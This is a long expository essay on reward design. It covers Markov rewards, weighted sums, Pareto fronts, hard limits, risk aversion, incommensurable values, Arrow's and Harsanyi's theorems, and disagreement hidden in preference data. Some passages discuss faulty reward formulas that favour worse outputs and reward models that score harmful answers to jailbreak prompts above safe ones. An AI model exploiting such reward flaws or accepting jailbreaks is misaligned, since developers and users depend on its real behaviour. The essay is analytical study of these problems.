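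The fifth axiom makes the claim more substantial, because many reasonable preferences fail it. However, enough memory can turn any history-dependent reward into a Markov one, so how informative the claim is depends on how much memory the designer allows. It is useful to learn that the photography task needs one extra fact, but not that some reward exists if the taxi remembers everything. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses cases between these extremes. It sets out axioms for preferences over full histories and uses them as a basis for reducing the history to a smaller state.

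### An argument from evolution

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* accepts the theorem of Bowling and colleagues but argues that living things do not meet the theorem's conditions. The paper distinguishes an organism's ultimate goal, surviving long enough to reproduce, from the goals that serve it, such as staying warm or finding food.

The paper argues that the ultimate goal violates completeness. Evolution fills different niches with different organisms, and there is no fact about whether grass or a grasshopper is the better solution. Survival is also a threshold, with nothing to maximise beyond it.

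This part of the argument is weak. The theorem applies to the preferences of somebody who has a goal, and the paper describes evolution as having no purpose. A grasshopper can have consistent goals without ranking itself against grass. A utility function can also easily represent a threshold, by giving survival a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0.

The argument about the smaller goals is better. An animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its average risk below a limit has a constrained goal, which can violate independence. Its best policy might be to forage on a random half of days, whereas maximising an expected reward never requires random choices. But the paper bases this argument on the fact that temperature, acidity and similar variables have lethal limits. Those limits apply to an animal's actual temperature, not to an average over what might happen, and a reward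 can represent them if death is modelled as a step with a discount of 0. The argument therefore succeeds only for animals whose goals include a limit on average risk, and the paper offers little evidence that animals have such goals.

### What a designer can do with the theorem

The theorem is most useful for diagnosing problems. If a taxi keeps returning by the same road it left on, however much Alice adjusts the rewards, she can check whether her preference between two futures depends on something in the past that the state doesn't record. If it does, she should add that fact to the state rather than keep adjusting the rewards.

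Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for constructing the reward and discount from Alice's preferences. Alice compares single steps with each other and with the same steps done twice in a row, and the algorithm then searches for break-even gambles like the passenger's. If a minute in a traffic jam is worth −2 and two such minutes are worth −3, then −3 = −2 + γ × (−2), so the discount γ is 0.5.

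The algorithm is efficient relative to the number of possible steps, but that number can be enormous. With 1,000 possible steps, it would need roughly 22,000 comparisons to sort about 2,000 short histories before searching for any break-even points. Even a camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels can produce more than 10³⁰ different images. For a real taxi, someone would have to generalise from a small number of comparisons, and the theorem does not guarantee that they would do so correctly.

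The algorithm also assumes that Alice's preferences satisfy the axioms. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have found that people's choices often violate them. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal can be rational even if people pursue it irrationally. The theorem can then still apply to the goal, but a designer usually has to learn the goal by asking people or watching them. If the passenger gave 0.93 instead of 0.90 as her break-even point for being carsick, the winding road would become the better choice.

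Whether a single reward can express Alice's goal also depends on how she states it. Abel and colleagues proved that a task may be expressed by one reward in one environment and a different reward in another, with no single reward that works in both. They define a task as a set of instructions about what to do in each situation, and the same turn may lead to the airport in one city and away from it in another. Bowling and colleagues define goals by the histories that result, without reference to any particular environment. A designer who expects to use a taxi in several cities therefore has a reason to specify what should happen on a trip and let the taxi work out the turns.

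She might also use something other than a Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. It treats one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. With linear temporal logic, for example, she could state a rule such as "never enter a bus lane" and rank policies by their probability of obeying it. She could also rank policies by their long-run average reward.

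In many pairs of methods for specifying tasks, each method can express some tasks that the other can't. For example, reward machines, linear temporal logic and long-run averages can each express some tasks that the other two can't. A few very broad methods can express everything that narrower ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these broad methods is practical to optimise in general. Their comparison covers only policies that respond to the current state, so some results might differ for agents with memory. A designer who finds that a Markov reward cannot express her task may have to choose between a method that expresses it exactly and one that existing algorithms can optimise well.

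## Combining several goals by weights, limits and constraints

If a taxi loses one point per minute and two per kilowatt-hour, its score combines two goals in one number. Researchers call this *scalarisation*, and its most common form is a weighted sum. Sometimes market prices can supply the weights. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a mine produces several minerals, and if the owner only wants money, the weight of each mineral is its price per kilo. Safety and punctuality have no market price, so a taxi's designers have to choose the weights themselves, and no choice of weights will produce some reasonable policies.

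### A policy that no weights select

Suppose an operator scores three policies from 0 to 10 on two goals:

| Policy | Safety | Punctuality |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 |
| Hasty | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 |

If safety has a weight of w and punctuality a weight of 1 − w, the cautious policy scores 10w, the hasty policy scores 10(1 − w), and the moderate policy always scores 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, and the moderate policy never has the highest score.

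An engineer who wanted the taxi to follow the moderate policy could not get it by adjusting the weights. As she raised the weight on safety, w, the taxi would stay hasty until w passed 0.5, then switch straight to cautious. A rule that maximises the worse of a policy's two scores does pick the moderate policy, because its worse score is 4 and the others' is 0.

Switching from any of these policies to another makes the operator lose on one goal. A policy is on the *Pareto front* if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. A policy that scored (3, 4) would not be on it, because the moderate policy is equally punctual and safer. On a graph of the two scores, the moderate policy lies below the straight line joining the cautious and hasty ones. Weighted sums find only policies on the outer edge of the plotted points, called the *convex hull*. If the moderate policy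 had scored (6, 6), it would have been on that edge, and equal weights would have picked it.

### Averaging before or after combining

The operator could also alternate between the cautious and hasty policies from one trip to the next. The average would be (5, 5), which is better than the moderate policy on both goals. The moderate policy is therefore preferable only if the result of each trip matters, not just the average.

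Discounting doesn't necessarily change this. If the discount factor per trip is above 2/3, the taxi gets a higher discounted total on both goals by alternating, starting with a cautious trip. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar example published by White in 1982.

The operator's choice depends on whether it averages the scores before or after combining them. Let u be the rule that takes the worse score:

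| | Combine the averages | Average the combined scores |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | u(5, 5) = 5 | ½ × u(10, 0) + ½ × u(0, 10) = 0 |
| Moderate | u(4, 4) = 4 | 4 |

Hayes and colleagues call these the *scalarised expected return* and the *expected scalarised return*. In their example, a commuter with a flexible employer can judge a route by its average, because being early on some days can make up for being late on others. If her employer fines her every time she is late, she has to judge each journey separately. Both orders give the same result with a weighted sum, so designers who use one may never notice that they had a choice.

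Mixing policies is not always acceptable. Roijers and colleagues point out that a doctor shouldn't choose a patient's treatment by tossing a coin. Where mixing is acceptable, an algorithm only has to find the policies on the convex hull, because for any other policy, some mixture of these is at least as good. They conclude that an algorithm needs the whole Pareto front only when random choices are forbidden, the combining rule might not be a weighted sum, and nobody knows the rule in advance.

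Rules such as judging by the worse score also make learning harder, because the best action can depend on what has already happened. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent can finish with rewards of (4, 4) or (0, 5). If its totals so far are (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) to reach (7, 7). If its totals are (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) to reach (5, 5), because (4, 4) would bring it to (9, 4), whose worse total is only 4. Standard learning methods rely on future rewards simply adding to past ones, so they can't learn to choose this way unless the agent keeps track of its totals.

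### Hard limits

A weighted sum lets success on one goal make up for failure on another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) objects to this in language model training, because a high score for helpfulness can hide a serious safety violation. It recommends strict priorities or fixed limits where safety, law or privacy is at stake.

Limits cause a difficulty of their own. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest average punctuality, r₁, provided that r₂, the margin by which expected collisions stay below a limit, averages at least zero. It has three options, written as (r₁, r₂):

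A = (1, 0), B = (3, −1), C = (0, 1)

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But an even chance of B or C averages (1.5, 0), while an even chance of A or C averages (0.5, 0.5). Both averages are within the limit and the first is more punctual, so the company prefers the mixture with B. This reversal violates the independence axiom, so no utility function can represent the company's preferences.

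A weighted sum can make the mixture of B and C tie for the best choice, but no weight makes it the only best choice. If each unit of r₂ is worth 1.5 units of r₁, A scores 1, while B, C and any mixture of the two score 1.5. A company that followed this sum could just as well run B every day, which breaks the limit. With a lower weight on r₂ it would always choose B, and with a higher one it would always choose C.

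Some people would conclude that one number is too weak. Companies and regulators often set limits on averages. The goal is easy to understand, and Roijers and colleagues describe several algorithms that can pursue it.

Alternatively, we could conclude that a limit of this kind is not a coherent final goal. Suppose the company tosses a coin to choose between B and C, and it lands on B. Under its rule, the company should now switch to A if it can, even though it planned for this result and has learned nothing new about the roads. The fact that the coin might have landed on C also doesn't help anyone injured under B.

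The second conclusion is more convincing when the average covers only what might have happened. The company presumably cares about the collisions themselves, and uses the limit because nobody wants to put a price on them. But if B and C are policies for two halves of a large fleet, the average covers collisions that actually happen, and the company can limit their number in a year. A utility function over the whole year's record can represent that limit by dropping sharply where the count exceeds it.

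Strict priorities can also go wrong when turned into a formula. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trained a small language model to write research proposals, using another model to check each proposal against nine items. Five were primary, including feasibility and method, and four were secondary, including writing and length. The reward was supposed to put the primary items first. According to the published formula, a proposal that meets at least four primary items earns one point for each primary item it meets, and any other proposal earns one point for each item it meets, primary or secondary. A proposal that meets three primary items and all four secondary items therefore earns seven points, more than the five earned by a proposal that meets every primary item.

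A proposal with three primary items and all four secondary ones scores 7. If the model improves it by meeting a fourth primary item, the score falls to 4, and even a perfect proposal scores only 5. Training still helped, as the trained model's proposals met about 3.2 of the five primary items on average after feedback, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model. The scoring fault may have done little harm because few proposals met enough primary items to trigger it.

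### Aversion to risk

A single reward function can represent some kinds of risk aversion if it can depend on what has already happened. Suppose a driver must earn £100 by the evening to keep his taxi. For his last fare, he can choose a customer who will certainly pay £30 or one who is equally likely to pay £50 or nothing. If he has £80, he should take the certain £30. If he has £60, he should gamble, because £30 wouldn't be enough. A utility of 1 for reaching £100 and 0 for falling short represents his goal exactly, but a reward based on it has to take account of his earnings so far.

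Other kinds of preference have no utility function. Suppose an investor ranks gambles by their average minus their variance, which measures how spread out the results are. A free ticket with an even chance of £4 or nothing has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2. He would therefore turn it down, since having nothing scores 0, even though the ticket can't lose him money. As with limits on averages, one can say either that a single number is too weak to express this preference or that the preference is a poor final goal, but here the second answer is easier to accept.

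### What extra rewards can express

Some objectives rank policies by their average scores on several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward can express such an objective only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot express the goal of maximising the lowest average, giving one reward strict priority, or maximising one reward while setting a limit on another. They reach a similar conclusion about most forms of risk aversion.

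*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2022) shows that for almost any set of acceptable policies that make no random choices, some list of Markov rewards can separate them from the unacceptable ones. The exceptions include policies that differ only in situations they never reach, such as the two taxi policies that treated buses differently in a town the taxi never entered.

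Constraints can express Alice's wish for photographs of both roads, which no single Markov reward could. She could use one reward to count drives on the motorway and another to count drives through town, and require at least 1 of each. A trip by both roads scores (1, 1) and passes, while trips that use the same road twice fail because they score (2, 0) or (0, 2).

This works only if the taxi makes no random choices. If it tossed a coin between taking the motorway both ways and going through town both ways, it would average (1, 1) but never photograph both roads on one trip. Having the taxi remember which road it took on the way out avoids this problem, so extra rewards aren't always the best solution.

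### The reply to "Reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues argue that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and that methods designed for several objectives solve only special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar is the special case, because a single reward is a list of length one and an agent that can handle lists can handle it too. In a later summary, they say that converting a list to a single number always takes away some of the agent's abilities. They also point out that weighted sums miss policies in the concave parts of a Pareto front, and that no scalar can represent strict priorities.

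Silver and colleagues have a good answer to part of this objection. An agent with a list of scores still has to choose one policy. Roijers and colleagues, who include Vamplew, themselves assume that somebody reduces the list to a single utility before the agent acts, even if only mentally. If the resulting preferences satisfy the axioms, a scalar can represent them. The moderate policy is a problem for weighted sums, but an operator who cares about each trip could give the taxi a reward equal to the worse of its two scores at the end of every trip. Maximising this single reward leads to the moderate policy. This answer doesn't cover strict priorities or limits on averages, which violate the axioms.

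Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger argument about changing priorities. In the first taxi example, doubling the energy penalty made the road through town better than the motorway. A taxi that had recorded minutes and kilowatt-hours separately could work this out at once, but one that had stored only the total scores would have to relearn which road was better.

However, the original hypothesis allows an agent to observe minutes and kilowatt-hours while being rewarded with one number. The agent could learn to predict both, and use those predictions when its reward changed. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent might develop a similar ability on its own, but think it more practical for designers to build it in. This is sensible engineering advice, and Silver and colleagues could follow it without giving up their hypothesis.

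Vamplew and colleagues also assess the abilities that reward is supposed to produce. They agree that one reward could produce knowledge, imitation and a basic form of language, but doubt that it could account for how people use language, since a speaker may want to persuade someone while keeping their trust. This example doesn't require a second reward, though, because trust is useful later. A salesperson who cares only about lifetime sales has a reason not to deceive a regular customer.

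The biological evidence that Vamplew and colleagues give against a single objective has a similar weakness. Animals have separate drives for food, water and company, and several signals regulate salt alone. Some brain regions seem to put rewards on a common scale, but food counts for more when the animal is hungry. However, a scalar reward can also depend on the animal's condition, and Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution optimises only reproductive fitness. Their evidence supports the view that an intelligent agent benefits from several internal signals, which Silver and colleagues could also accept.

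Finally, they argue that a single objective is dangerous even if it produces intelligence. They compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They prefer an agent that keeps its goals separate, explains its trade-offs, and lets people review and adjust them. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a robot that breaks a vase. An agent with one score might explain only that avoiding the vase would have lowered its score by 3.451, while an agent with separate scores could explain that swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. Its owner could then question that estimate, or decide that bumping into the dog would have been less serious than the robot had rated it.

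This is a benefit, but only for goals that someone has listed. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their approach might not keep a superhuman system under control.

### Checking the weights

Most designers use a weighted sum, so they need a way to find out what their weights imply. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues' study of nineteen publications, offers one method, which is to calculate how likely a crash must be for driving and staying parked to have the same expected reward.

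Suppose a successful trip earns 10 points, staying put earns 0 and a crash earns −90. If p is the chance of a crash, driving is worth

10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p

This is zero when p is 0.1, so the designer has accepted up to one crash in every ten trips, even though a penalty nine times the reward for success may have looked strict. To accept no more than one crash in 100,000 trips, she would need a penalty of about a million points.

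Knox and colleagues converted these break-even points into distances and compared them with estimates for human drivers. Even under the most cautious reward function they could test, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would be acceptable. They also found that some reward functions gave a higher score to driving halfway and then crashing than to never setting off.

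These functions probably don't reflect their designers' views about safety. The taxis crashed only in simulation, and with a penalty of a million points, a program that had just started training might learn to stay parked. But a designer who uses a mild penalty to help a program learn needs a different objective to judge whether it is fit for the road. The indifference test needs only three scores and a line of algebra, so a designer can run it before training begins.

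Trying several sets of weights can also reveal better policies. Hayes and colleagues describe two studies of a clutch that had to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used one reward that covered both aims and got acceptable results. The second compared several ways of combining the aims, and some of its policies were better than any in the first.

### Recent experiments

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tests whether multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) programs actually miss the policies in the dents in the Pareto front. It uses a simple game in which a submarine looks for treasure. More distant treasures are worth more, but each step carries a one-point penalty. The game has ten treasures, and the best route to each is on the Pareto front, which curves inwards so that weighted sums favour the two ends.

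They trained one program with 11 different sets of weights. They then trained it again with the *Chebyshev* rule, which measures how far each option falls short of an ideal score on each goal, multiplies these shortfalls by the weights, and picks the option whose largest result is smallest. For the taxi, with an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, the largest unweighted shortfalls are 10, 10 and 6, so this rule picks the moderate policy. A third method, Pareto Q-learning, used no weights and kept every combination of scores that no other combination beat. The results are averages over ten runs:

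| Method | Best routes found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev rule | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |

The weighted sum found only the nearest and the farthest treasure, as the theory predicts. The Chebyshev rule did worse than it could in theory, since suitable weights can make any policy on the front the best one. The program applied the rule one step at a time, and scores combined this way don't add up across steps, which may explain the failure.

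*Hypervolume*, a common measure of success, is the area that a set of solutions covers on the graph, measured from a reference point that represents a poor outcome. The complete front would have scored 801.84, so the weighted sum achieved 97 per cent of the possible hypervolume even though it missed eight of the ten routes. A researcher who looked only at hypervolume could easily overlook the missing routes.

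In a second game, with three goals and a front of unknown shape, the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev rule, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49. Neither method found more than 14 different solutions from 64 sets of weights, so much of the training was wasted. Pareto Q-learning was impractical because the game had too many situations to store. The method that did best in the small game may therefore be of little use in a large one, and the case against weighted sums depends on the shape of the front.

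In these games, the program received the correct score for each goal. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a harder problem in which the program had to learn the scores from people's judgements. Two simulated teachers with conflicting aims, such as making a robot run fast and saving energy, compared pairs of short clips, and the program learned a separate reward for each teacher. It then trained six policies with different weights on the two rewards.

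The researchers ran LEMUR five times in each of four simulated settings: a lunar lander, two running robots and a robot arm closing a drawer. It came closest to a version of the program that knew the teachers' true scores. Two simpler programs, one that averaged the learned rewards and one that pooled all the judgements into a single reward, made almost no progress. Compared with PbMORL, an earlier method that also trained six policies, LEMUR had a clearly higher hypervolume for one of the running robots (3.67 million against 2.27 million), but about the same in the other three settings.

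The comparison with the simpler programs favors LEMUR. Adikari and colleagues scored each teacher's satisfaction using whichever of the six policies suited that teacher best, while a program with one policy was scored on that policy for both teachers. Some of LEMUR's advantage may come from having several policies to choose from. This is useful if an operator can select a policy for each occasion, but not if one taxi has to serve both aims on the same trip.

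Each of the six policies also maximised a weighted sum, so the experiment supports learning goals separately and choosing the weights later, but it is not evidence that weighted sums fail. Adikari and colleagues also tried the method with human teachers, who made 200 comparisons each in less than half an hour and obtained a running style that balanced speed with low effort. The teachers were the researchers themselves, so it is still unclear how well the method works with people who don't know what input it needs.

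## Values that resist comparison and people who disagree

The taxi passenger could say at what odds she would risk missing her flight to avoid feeling sick. Some options are harder to compare this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because a legal career that paid £1,000 a year more still wouldn't seem better than the musical one.

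### The small-improvement argument

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls this reasoning the small-improvement argument. Let A be the legal career, A+ the same career with slightly higher pay, and B the musical career:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A is not better than B, worse than B, or equally good.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, which contradicts the third line. The same reasoning rules out a single objective function, because if neither career has the higher score, their scores are equal, and any improvement to one must put it ahead.

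Few people dispute that the choice feels this way, but they disagree about why.

| Reading | What is true of the two careers | Whether one function can rank them |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Yes, but it is hard to find |
| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that law is better | Several functions are equally acceptable |
| Incomparability | No comparison between them holds | No |
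| Parity | They are comparable, but not as better, worse or equal | No |

The vagueness reading, whose best-known defender is John Broome, treats "better" like "bald", which has borderline cases that counting a man's hairs won't settle. Chang supports parity with a second argument, which starts from the judgement that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang thinks one small difference can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo.

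This resembles the old puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so vagueness may explain this case too. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that Raz's kind of example can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, so she argues against the vagueness explanation separately.

Someone designing an objective most needs to know whether a person can't rank careers because she knows too little about them. If so, a year in each job might reveal the right ranking. If she still can't rank them after that, more information probably won't help, and a single function would impose a ranking she doesn't have.

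### A set of functions that must agree

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann studied preferences without the completeness axiom. He looked for a single function that respects every preference a person does have. Such a function would score the better-paid legal career above the ordinary one, but it would also have to give the musical career a score, so nobody could tell from the scores which rankings were really hers.

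A set of functions avoids this problem. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, show that preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms correspond to a set U of utility functions. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the rule for a finite number of outcomes:

A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for A as for B, for every u in U

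If the person can compare everything, one function is enough. If she can't, she might have two, with u₁ giving more weight to income and u₂ to artistic satisfaction:

| Career | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 |
| Better-paid law | 9 | 5 |
| Music | 4 | 8 |
| Teaching | 5 | 5 |

Better-paid law scores higher than ordinary law on both functions, so she prefers it. Music scores higher than both legal careers on u₂ but lower on u₁, so it remains unranked against either, as in Raz's example.

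She also doesn't rank teaching against law or music. But a coin toss between law and music has an expected value of 6 on both functions, so she must prefer the toss to teaching. This preference follows from the independence axiom, but she might reasonably find it odd, since she wouldn't say that either result of the toss is better than teaching.

An optimiser with this set of functions can discard any option that another beats on every function, but it still needs a way to choose from what is left. Amartya Sen argues that a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better, which would let the optimiser pick law or music arbitrarily. Chang thinks only a comparison can justify a choice, so she disagrees with Sen when two options are incomparable. She would allow either option if they were on a par.

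### Losing money through a series of trades

A common defence of completeness is that people with incomplete preferences can lose money and get nothing in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with Raz's careers. Suppose the person has chosen music, worth (4, 8) on the two functions, over law, worth (8, 4).

1. She gets the chance of a slightly worse legal career, worth (7, 3). It is unranked against music, so she may accept it.
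2. She then gets the chance of a slightly worse musical career, worth (3, 7). It is unranked against her legal career, so she may accept that too.
3. Finally, she can have her original musical career back for a small fee. It is better on both functions, even after the fee, so she pays.

She is now back where she started with less money, and the offers could begin again.

The argument's weak point is that her preferences permit the first two trades but don't require them. A person with incomplete preferences could therefore avoid the loss by declining to trade, whereas someone who prefers law to music, music to teaching and teaching to law has a reason to make every trade.

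She can decline on principle if she remembers her earlier choices. Broome argues that in choosing music over law, she also chose it over any worse legal career, so she has already decided to refuse the first trade. A program could do the same by keeping a list of the options it had turned down or given up, and refusing anything worse than one of them. If it started with music and was never offered the better legal career, it could accept the worse one but would then refuse the worse musical career.

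This reply seems to work, but it means that two people with the same preferences may respond differently to the same offer because they have different pasts. Broome also allows a person to change her mind if she disowns her earlier choice, even though she may end up worse off. He thinks something is wrong only if she endorses both choices at the same time.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a larger argument built on trades like these, that a highly capable AI system would avoid sure losses and would therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximised expected utility. Bales rejects this argument, but mainly for reasons unrelated to completeness. For example, an agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but nobody has shown how to make it accept a guaranteed loss.

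Bales is more sympathetic to the argument about completeness. Elliott Thornley had argued that no such argument works for AI systems, but Bales suspects that one does. They differ partly because Thornley asks whether a system will actually decide by maximising expected utility, while Bales asks whether its behaviour will look that way. An agent that always sticks to its earlier choices may look as if it has complete preferences, even when it could just as well have chosen differently at the start.

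Bales also doubts that complete protection from bad trades would be worth having. It helps only if somebody knows the agent's preferences and can offer the right sequence of trades. Even then, a swindler could usually do better by giving the agent false information. Making every preference consistent also takes computing power and development effort that could go towards other abilities, such as understanding financial markets.

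Company boards, he points out, survive fierce competition even though majority voting can give them circular preferences. Three directors of a taxi company might rank its plans for next year's profits like this:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | New cars | Lower fares | Higher wages |
| Greg | Lower fares | Higher wages | New cars |
| Hana | Higher wages | New cars | Lower fares |

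On a board of three directors, Farah and Hana outvote Greg to put new cars above lower fares, Farah and Greg outvote Hana to put lower fares above higher wages, and Greg and Hana outvote Farah to put higher wages above new cars. Because the board's preferences form a cycle, no objective function can represent them, although a separate function could represent each director's preferences.

### Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's

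Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn the rankings of a finite group of people into one complete and transitive ranking of at least three options. He wanted such a rule to meet four conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
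- No one person's preferences always decide the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four.

Four years later, John Harsanyi reached a much more encouraging result. He assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that society's preferences do too. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is as well. Society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

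u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ

Here each θ is one person's weight and γ is a constant that doesn't affect any ranking. If society must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every person does, none of the weights can be negative.

When two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be too. Society's utility can therefore depend only on the individual utilities. An even chance of two outcomes must also be worth the average of their utilities, both to each person and to society. Any function of the individual utilities that preserves these averages must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

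Arrow's third condition forbids such a sum. Suppose a council is choosing whether to put a taxi rank at the station, which Anna prefers, or at the hospital, which Ben prefers, and gives them equal weight:

| | Anna's utilities (station, hospital) | Ben's utilities (station, hospital) | Totals (station, hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben cares more | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.7, 1.4 |
| Anna cares more | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.6 | 1.4, 0.7 |

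Anna ranks the station first and Ben ranks the hospital first in both rows, so Arrow's condition requires the council to make the same choice in both. The sum favours the hospital in one row and the station in the other because it reflects how much each of them cares.

Harsanyi also asks for less than Arrow does. He takes one set of individual preferences as given and assumes that society already has a consistent ranking, whereas Arrow wants a rule that constructs a ranking from any preferences people might have. The two theorems are compatible, but Harsanyi's is of limited help to the council because it doesn't provide the weights. Doubling all of Ben's utilities would change none of his own choices but would double his influence unless the council halved his weight, so someone still has to decide how to compare his scale with Anna's.

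His assumptions can also be disputed. The operator who would rather toss a coin than choose which of two customers gets a taxi rejects the independence axiom for society, even if both customers accept it for themselves. Danan and colleagues also cite several results in which the weighted sum fails when people disagree about probabilities. If Anna expects the station to flood and Ben doesn't, the council may have no consistent way to respect both their beliefs and their wishes.

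Danan and colleagues extend Harsanyi's theorem to incomplete preferences. Under suitable conditions, society has a set of utility functions, each a weighted sum of individual utilities. For example, a council might agree only that neither Anna nor Ben should count more than twice as much as the other. A plan that gives Anna 3 units of utility and takes 1 from Ben is an improvement under every weighting the council allows. If the plan takes 2 from Ben, its value is 6 − 2 = 4 when Anna counts double and 3 − 4 = −1 when Ben does, so the council can't rank it against doing nothing.

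### Disagreement hidden in training data

Developers of language models often ask many people which of two answers they prefer, then train a single reward model to predict those choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study choices that depend on *hidden context*, which is information the reward model isn't given, such as who made the comparison. They prove that the standard method ranks answers by *Borda count*, which here means an answer's average probability of beating another. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

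Suppose people compare three answers to a question about getting to the airport: a short one, a detailed one and a rambling one. Sixty per cent prefer them in that order. The other 40 per cent like detail, so they rank the detailed answer first, the rambling one second and the short one last.

| Answer | Share preferring it to the short one | Share preferring it to the detailed one | Share preferring it to the rambling one | Average |
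|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short answer beats each of the others in a direct vote, but the reward model gives the detailed one the highest score. This may be a sensible compromise, since nobody puts the detailed answer last. However, the detailed answer wins only because the rambling answer is in the data. Without it, the short answer would win by 60 per cent to 40, although nobody would have changed their mind about either. Borda count therefore violates Arrow's third condition.

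Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that averaging also gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the people who prefer the short answer claimed to like the rambling one more than the detailed one, the averages would become 60 per cent for the short answer, 50 for the rambling one and 40 for the detailed one, so the short answer would win.

Their own example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility by reading about it and 20 per cent gain 50. Mentioning the grant then gains an average of 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units per user, but users prefer answers without it in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

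More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because a student who badly needs the grant and one who is only mildly curious give the same answer when asked which reply they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data. Such methods can recover it if hidden context affects every answer in the same way, as with certain kinds of random error. They also acknowledge that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be useful, because letting a few people with extreme views decide could be dangerous.

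They tested their ideas on a set of comparisons from Anthropic. People had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, without giving the combined model any label for which criterion people had used. They then checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

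| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people disagreed or judged by different standards. One version of the method detected the conflict in the combined data without any label identifying it. Differences between the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the combined data.

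A developer can then judge each answer by the low end of its range. In another version of the method, this cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1 per cent to 13.4 per cent, with no loss of accuracy about helpfulness. These figures describe only the reward models, since the researchers did not train chatbots with them. The hidden conflict was also between two sets of instructions, and disagreements between people's values may be harder to detect. A cautious rule won't always settle those disagreements fairly. For example, it might make the college chatbot even less likely to mention the Pell Grant.

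*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accepts the Borda result but, citing Dai and Fleisig, notes a limit to the comparison with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous variety of related answers and changes as developers collect more data. The theorem therefore explains the general tendency of pooled training better than it predicts what a particular chatbot will say.

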